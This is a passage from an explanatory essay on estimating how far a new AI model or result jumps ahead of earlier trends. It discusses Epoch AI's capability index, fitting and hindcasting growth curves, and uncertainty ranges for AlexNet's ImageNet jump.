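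If the slopes differ, the analyst needs at least two shared models to estimate the new benchmark's difficulty and slope, and more than two to check the link. An error in the link affects every model on one side of it. Suppose GPT-5 mini had seen some of the contest problems in training and would otherwise have scored 60%. The older model's expected FrontierMath score would then be 14% instead of 6%, so the original link would have made older models look too weak compared with newer ones. On the combined scale, the error would look like a burst of progress when developers moved from the old benchmark to the new one.

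Scores near 0% or 100% are of little use for linking benchmarks. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* gives the information in a test question as the chance of answering correctly times the chance of answering incorrectly. This product is 0.25 for a question that a model answers correctly half the time, and about 0.05 for one it answers correctly 95% of the time. Epoch AI therefore includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting each benchmark's scores to a common range.

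The ECI also uses a form of pooling. Epoch AI assumes that the benchmarks' slopes come from a shared distribution and estimates its spread from the data, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope close to the typical one.

Once an analyst has estimated a new benchmark's difficulty and slope, they can use the long trend in ability to estimate a jump on it. Suppose the best models have an ability of 140 and have been gaining 12 points a year. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, the best score should now be about 25%, and in six months, at an ability of 146, about 53%. If a model scores 72% then, its ability is about 150. The trend would have taken ten months to reach that level, so the model is four months early. This method requires enough results on the benchmark to estimate its difficulty and slope, but not a long history.

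That requirement is hardest to meet on the newest benchmarks, where nearly all scores are close to zero. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) suspected that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If it does, the first model to do well on one will seem further ahead than it is.

### A trend from 38 benchmarks

Single benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks, fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairings. Their series ran from 2023 to late 2025 in the main analysis, and from 2019 in a longer version with about 100 extra scores. The early part of the longer series has only a handful of models.

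The ability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Each year's gain was about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit did not use release dates, so the straight line isn't simply built into the method. The rate was also similar when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, with the middle 95% of estimates running from 0.43 to 0.64.

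A straight-line trend on this scale still depends on the logistic formula. An analyst could stretch the top of the ability scale and adjust every benchmark's curve to match, and the expected scores would be exactly the same but the trend would speed up. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fit the scores about as well. Epoch AI says only that, "in theory", a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale.

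The estimated rate still depends on the chosen window when benchmarks are combined. Starting in 2019 lowers it from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line with one bend to the series from 2023, and it rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had an ability of 2.16 in September 2024, compared with 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet about three months earlier. That gain equals a year of progress at the slower rate, or about six months at the faster one.

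| Earlier rate from | Units a year | o1-mini ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 onwards | 0.55 | about 5 months |
| 2019 onwards | 0.42 | about 7 months |
| 2023 to April 2024 | 0.35 | about 9 months |

Of the three windows, only the shortest leaves out later results, so its figure of nine months is the fairest, although it relies on little more than a year of data.

Ho and colleagues also checked what a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have predicted. Extending the trend up to then in a straight line slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose a date just before reasoning models appeared to make the test as hard as possible, and every model that later raised the frontier was a reasoning model. Extending the series that starts in 2019 underestimated progress by more, because its slow early years lowered the estimated rate.

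### False alarms about acceleration

A long series might also reveal an acceleration sooner. To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated abilities that suddenly began rising twice as fast, generated benchmark scores from them, and fitted a line with one bend to the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a threshold. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times its normal level made detection take about four times as long.

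The method also often raised false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has sped up, and the method always detects a real speed-up, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The simulations may also be too favourable to the method, because they gave each model a single ability, as the method assumes.

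In the real data, the slope ratio at the April 2024 bend was 1.95. This is so close to the preset threshold of 2 that it shouldn't count as a clear yes or no. METR's time horizons also bend at about that date, although the two series share many of the same models.

### One ability or several

Combining benchmarks assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested a similar idea on 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with methods that psychologists use to study general intelligence. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the single weighted combination of scores that explained the most variation between models accounted for 90% of it.

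Much of that agreement arises because later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, the share fell to 77%. This figure is more relevant to a jump, which depends on whether a model is better than others of its time. Among models with the same general score, those that did well on graduate-level science questions tended to do worse on school arithmetic and coding.

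A single ability may also describe later models less well than those of 2023. Krakauer found that a single ability explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. The drop doesn't establish this, because each period had only seven models and his tests never confirmed a second ability. Only four models from after September 2024 had enough scores, too few to test.

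Ho and colleagues found that some model families specialise. Claude models did better than expected from their general ability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An analyst who links two benchmarks mainly through Claude models would therefore misjudge how difficult they are for other models.

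Researchers have to remake the links between benchmarks constantly because the set of useful benchmarks keeps changing. Krakauer calls this changing set a moving battery. Once a benchmark saturates, developers stop reporting scores on it. In his data, early models have no scores on benchmarks that didn't yet exist, and late models often have none on the old ones. More than half of the possible scores are missing, and the gaps are largest among the scores needed to link old benchmarks to new ones.

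Krakauer also shows how little can be learned from each benchmark alone. He fitted three curves to the best score so far on each of five benchmarks, with 7 to 10 data points per benchmark. He chose between the curves with AIC, which penalises extra parameters, as BIC does, and is better when lower.

| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz (a lopsided S-curve) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
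| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

On three of the five benchmarks, the AIC values of the best and worst curves are within 2.3 of each other, which is a weak basis for choosing. The curve with the best AIC for HumanEval levels off at 104%, an impossible score. AIC also favours complicated curves when there are few points. The standard correction for small samples adds at least 20 to the logistic curve's value on MMLU and at most 8 to the straight line's, which reverses the choice. It also makes a straight line the best choice for HumanEval. The shape of the curve is still uncertain with seven to ten points, which is more than most benchmarks have.

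### Jumps in a single domain

A combined trend shows how far ahead a model is in general ability, which may not be what the analyst wants to know. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks that each rise by 12 points a year. A new model is on trend on eight of them and a year ahead on the two coding benchmarks. Its index is then 2.4 points above the trend, or about two and a half months of progress. Anthropic used its own index to calculate a five-month jump for Mythos Preview, and that figure is also an average of this kind.

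The weights also depend on which benchmarks happen to exist. Ho and colleagues point out that their method uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. If developers publish many coding benchmarks and few for other skills, a model that is good at coding will get a higher score for general ability. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

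Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that for the first two, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from that domain's benchmarks alone. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, as in the general index. This makes every domain appear to progress at the same overall pace, so an analyst can use the indexes to spot a one-off jump in mathematics, but not to find out whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering for years.

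The general index had almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for the cyber index. Some models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general one. For the other domains, Epoch AI requires results on only two benchmarks per model. Two scores give only a rough estimate of a model's ability, so narrowing the index to one domain brings back some of the uncertainty that combining benchmarks was meant to reduce.

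## Testing a trend on later results and reporting a range

Combining benchmarks provides more data, but an analyst still has to choose which curve to extend. One way to choose is a hindcast, in which the analyst fits each candidate curve to the early results only and then measures how far its forecasts miss the later ones. Farmer and Lafond tested their cost forecasts this way, and Anthropic did a related check with a walk-forward analysis of its own index.

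A single hindcast can succeed or fail by luck. Ho and colleagues forecast from one date, September 2024, and slightly underestimated the progress that followed, but another starting date could have given a different answer. An expanding window repeats the test from many dates:

1. Fit every candidate curve to the first few results.
2. Forecast the later results and record the errors.
3. Add the next result to the data, refit the curves and forecast again.
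4. Continue until there is nothing left to forecast, then compare the curves' typical errors.

### A close fit can forecast badly

Suppose a benchmark's yearly scores are 10, 13, 15, 19, 21 and 24. One analyst fits a straight line, and another fits a cubic, a curve that can change direction twice. The table shows how well each fit does with the first four years of data, and then with the first five.

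| Data used | Curve | Typical miss on the data used | Forecast for year 5 (actual 21) | Forecast for year 6 (actual 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 4 | Line | 0.4 | 21.5 | 24.4 |
| Years 1 to 4 | Cubic | 0 | 28 | 45 |
| Years 1 to 5 | Line | 0.4 | – | 24.0 |
| Years 1 to 5 | Cubic | 0.4 | – | 22.6 |

A cubic has four adjustable numbers, so it passes exactly through any four scores. It therefore fits chance variation as if it were part of the trend, and the resulting errors grow quickly when the analyst extends the curve. The straight line misses all of the first four scores, but its forecasts for the next two are within half a point.

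METR's original method for estimating time horizons gives each AI model its own slope for how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simpler method gives all models the same slope. Separate slopes can always fit the data at least as well, because they could all be equal. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* compared the two methods on results held back from the fit, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

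Those tests held back tasks, so they measure how well a method estimates the horizons of existing models. They can't test the trend over time, because the fit doesn't use release dates. Testing the trend requires holding back later models.

Ge and colleagues had too few models to test their logistic and exponential curves on later results, and said that future data should decide which forecasts were better. Their simpler logistic curve failed the first such test, in the chart that Astral Codex Ten reproduced.

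Their two-component model is harder to test. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results before then can't distinguish between them. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI used an expanding window to find out whether AI progress had recently sped up. It used four measures of capability:

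- **ECI.** Epoch AI's general index, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5.
- **Time horizons.** METR's 50% horizons, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Mathematics.** An index that Epoch AI built from FrontierMath and several sets of contest-style problems, using item response theory.
- **WeirdML V2.** A similar index for unusual machine-learning problems, adjusted for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is out of reach.

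It prepared each history in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third carried the best result forward day by day, and the fourth drew a sloping line between records.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola. The other six were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend once, a curve whose slope grows with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The time horizons were on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that they double at a steady rate, and an exponential curve means that each doubling takes less time than the last.

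The first fit always used at least four or five results. From each cutoff date, Epoch AI measured the error on the next result and on all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use the six-month error as its main criterion, as a compromise between forecasting a meaningful distance ahead and having enough data to test. The error was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight. For the two series made of individual releases, Epoch AI also calculated the error with every day weighted equally, so that a busy month of releases would not dominate the score.

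Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winner depended on a few results. It dropped each result in turn, or each continuous tenth of a daily series, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best-performing curves. On a history with 20 results or fewer, one trial is at least 5% of the total, so a single influential result is enough to add another curve to the set. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

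| Measure | First forecast made from | Best forecaster | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Strong |
| Time horizons | January 2024 | Separate lines | Strong |
| Mathematics | September 2024 | Separate lines | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | One straight line | None |

On the three measures that sped up, reasoning models scored a one-off step higher than non-reasoning models and followed a trend about two to three times as steep. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. On any one measure, however, several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI said it could not determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the shape of the new trend. *METR's data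 can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, reached a similar conclusion.

WeirdML V2 may really have progressed at a steady rate. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that developers' recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. But the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in speed.

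### Limits of the test

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

The study also provides little evidence on whether progress will level off. None of its eight curves has a ceiling, as a logistic curve like Ge and colleagues' does, and Epoch AI constrained the quadratic and several others so that they could only be straight or speed up. The comparison was therefore only about how fast progress was growing.

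The procedure also provides fewer independent tests than it appears to. Only two non-overlapping six-month periods fit between January 2025 and the study's publication, and only three fit if the start is June 2024. Refitting after every release produces many more forecasts, but neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same models.

A hindcast keeps later results from affecting a curve's fitted parameters, but the analyst still chooses which curves to test with hindsight. Before September 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, so an analyst working then would have had no reason to include one. The separate lines' success is good evidence that they describe what happened, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it.

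Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem because nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit the data. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member revisits a forecast for 2026, made in January, that looked too cautious by February, though one early miss doesn't discredit a forecaster. METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take people longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

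### What happens with three earlier results

Epoch AI's procedure needs four or five results for its first fit, so it can't be used on a benchmark with only three. An analyst could instead fit each curve to the first two results and forecast the third. On the invented benchmark that scored 27, 30 and 34, the forecasts for the third year are 33.0 for a linear trend, 33.2 for a logistic, 33.3 for an exponential and 33.8 for a hyperbolic. The hyperbolic forecast is closest to the actual 34, but the four forecasts are less than a point apart and the standard error of one score is 1.5 points. If the next year's score were 50, choosing the hyperbola on this evidence would cut the jump size from 3.0 years to 1.4.

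ImageNet had only two results before AlexNet, so AlexNet is the first result that can test a trend. Extending a linear trend from the 2010 and 2011 winners gives a 2012 error rate of 23.4% using raw error, 23.6% using its logarithm, and 23.8% using its reciprocal. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, so all three forecasts miss by about 7 points, and they differ by less than half a point. Using AlexNet's result to choose the curve would also be circular, since it would favour whichever curve made that result least surprising.

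Even a long benchmark history may not be enough to test the forecast that matters. A 3-year jump relies on the earlier trend lasting more than three years, but Epoch AI tested forecasts only up to one year ahead.

The study can still help show what to check when the history is short. If the earlier results come from before reasoning models and the new one comes from a reasoning model, the earlier rate may be out of date. Doubling the invented benchmark's rate of 4 points a year reduces the jump size from 3 years to 1, and tripling it reduces the jump size to about four months. But the two- to threefold speed-up is an estimate on combined scales, mostly for mathematics and programming, so it is a reason to try a faster rate, not to correct the rate automatically.

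### AlexNet in nine versions

When the data can't determine the right curve, the analyst can calculate the jump size under every reasonable set of choices and report the spread. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. With a long enough history, a hindcast can help the analyst decide which choices are reasonable. For example, the analyst could calculate the jump under every curve in a set like Epoch AI's best-performing one. With only two or three results, the analyst has to rely on judgement.

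AI Impacts did part of this for AlexNet by reporting jumps of 3, 4 and 6 years for the three error scales. The size of the jump also depends on the 2011 result, which sets the earlier rate. In the grid below, the 2011 winner's error varies by one percentage point in each direction. The 2010 winner stays at 28.2%, the figure in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and AlexNet stays at 16.4%.

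| Scale | 2011 winner at 24.8% | 2011 winner at 25.8% (actual) | 2011 winner at 26.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 6.4 years |
| Log error | 2.2 years | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Reciprocal error | 3.2 years | 5.7 years | 11.8 years |

The nine estimates run from 1.5 to 11.8 years, and one exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Changing the scale roughly doubles the jump size, while moving the 2011 result from one end to the other roughly quadruples it. The middle column therefore considerably understates the uncertainty.

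The one-point shift represents chance variation in which teams entered the 2011 contest. Only four did, and a slightly better or worse best team could easily have changed the winning score by a point. Sampling error from the 100,000-image test set was much smaller, with a standard error of about 0.14 points at an error rate of 25.8%.

Other choices would add estimates to the grid. AI Impacts elsewhere gives AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which was the score of a version trained on extra images. Using that figure with the actual 2011 result raises the three estimates to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. Removing a whole team from the contest, as in the earlier calculation, changes the raw-error estimate far more.

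A grid like this shows which choices the answer depends on, and a reader who rejects one of them can ignore that row or column. It is not a confidence interval. One cell in nine is above ten years, but that doesn't make the chance of a ten-year jump one in nine, because nobody has shown that the cells are equally likely. An analyst could also make the middle of the range look firmly established by adding several nearly identical scales.

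### The "robust" label

AI Impacts used judgement to deal with the same uncertainty, calling a jump "robust" only if a researcher thought it clearly departed from an established trend.

AI Impacts found ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones. One event can produce several jumps. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set records for carrying both passengers and weapons. Among the individual jumps, 14 of the 39 that were at least a century were robust, compared with 6 of the 49 smaller ones.

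Some very large jumps are measured against trends with little data. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in speed across the Atlantic, but that trend consisted of two earlier crossings, which the researchers judged too few for the jump to count as robust. Most jumps on new AI benchmarks would not count as robust for the same reason.

However, researchers have to decide how much data makes a trend "established". AI Impacts labels the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, as robust despite having only a few earlier building heights to compare it with. The pyramid was nearly five times as tall as the previous record, which may make up for the sparse data. AI Impacts calculated that the Meidum Pyramid, built forty years later, was also more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but doesn't label it robust because nobody could say how the trend should have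 continued after Djoser.

The label also doesn't specify the size of the jump. A reader can be confident that the *Great Eastern*, a ship that is one of the ten events, was unusually large for its time without knowing whether it was 11 or 400 years early.

For bridges, AI Impacts reports something closer to the AlexNet grid. Eight bridges put the record for longest span more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and five of those jumps were robust to slight changes in how the researchers extended the trend. Only one of the five, the George Washington Bridge of 1931, also counted as a clear departure from an established trend. Robustness to small changes in the calculation is therefore an easier test to pass than clear departure from an established trend. A report that calls a jump "robust" needs to say which test the jump passed.

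### Whether a wide range is any use

A critic could reasonably object that a range of 1.5 to 11.8 years is too wide to be useful, and that it would have no upper end if the earlier rate were slightly slower. On this view, analysts should stop converting leads into years and report only that AlexNet beat the old record by 9.4 points.

The best reply is that the lower end of the range can still answer a question. Every version in the grid puts AlexNet at least 1.5 years ahead of the earlier trend, so that trend would not have reached AlexNet's score by the next yearly contest. AI Impacts argued similarly about the *Great Eastern*, using the Royal Navy's ships to put an upper limit on the earlier rate.

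A lower bound also needs less information than a central estimate. A new result is ahead of a linear trend only if the earlier rate was slower than

**break-even rate = (new score − last score) / elapsed years**

For AlexNet, this is 9.4 points a year. The estimated rate in the middle column, 2.4, is about a quarter of that. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the true rate was 1.4 or 3.4, as long as it was clearly below 9.4.

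The reply is weaker if a plausible rate lies near the break-even point. The University of Tokyo's team improved by 8.6 points between the 2010 and 2011 contests. If the whole field had been improving that fast, AlexNet would have been only about a month early. That rate is probably too high for the whole field, because the team was catching up with better ones, but the lower bound of 1.5 years depends on excluding it.

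Small leads often have no useful lower bound. METR says that its error bars for time horizons have historically been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A 20% longer horizon is about a quarter of a doubling, or 52 days at METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days. A lead that small could easily be zero, even though comparisons between models are a little more precise than the separate error bars.

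The usefulness of a wide range depends on the question. A range of 1.5 to 11.8 years is fairly clear evidence that AlexNet was ahead of its field, but it doesn't settle whether the jump was ten years or more, because ten is inside the range. A single figure of 4.1 years would seem to answer both questions, but only because it leaves out the choices that produced it.

### What to report

A jump size needs five pieces of information beside it. The last column of the table fills them in for AlexNet.

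| Item | What to state | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The benchmark and its version, which results count, and any differences in how people ran the tests | Winning error rates in the ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2012, without extra training images |
| Transformation | The scale on which the trend is a straight line, and why | Log error, because halving a small error rate is probably about as hard as halving a large one |
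| Window | The first and last results used for the earlier rate, with the new result and later ones left out | 2010 to 2011 |
| Number of earlier points | The count of separate results, not of days or interpolated values | Two |
| Range | The lowest and highest jump sizes, and the choices that produced them | 1.5 to 11.8 years, from three scales and a one-point change in the 2011 result |

If the range has no upper end, the report should give the jump as "at least" the lower bound. It also helps to say whether the analyst chose the curve and window before the new result came out, since choosing them afterwards can shrink or enlarge the estimated jump.

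AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead of a trend in log error estimated from two earlier contest winners, one year apart. This estimate ranges from 1.5 to 11.8 years when the calculation is repeated with three error scales and with the 2011 winner's score changed by one point.
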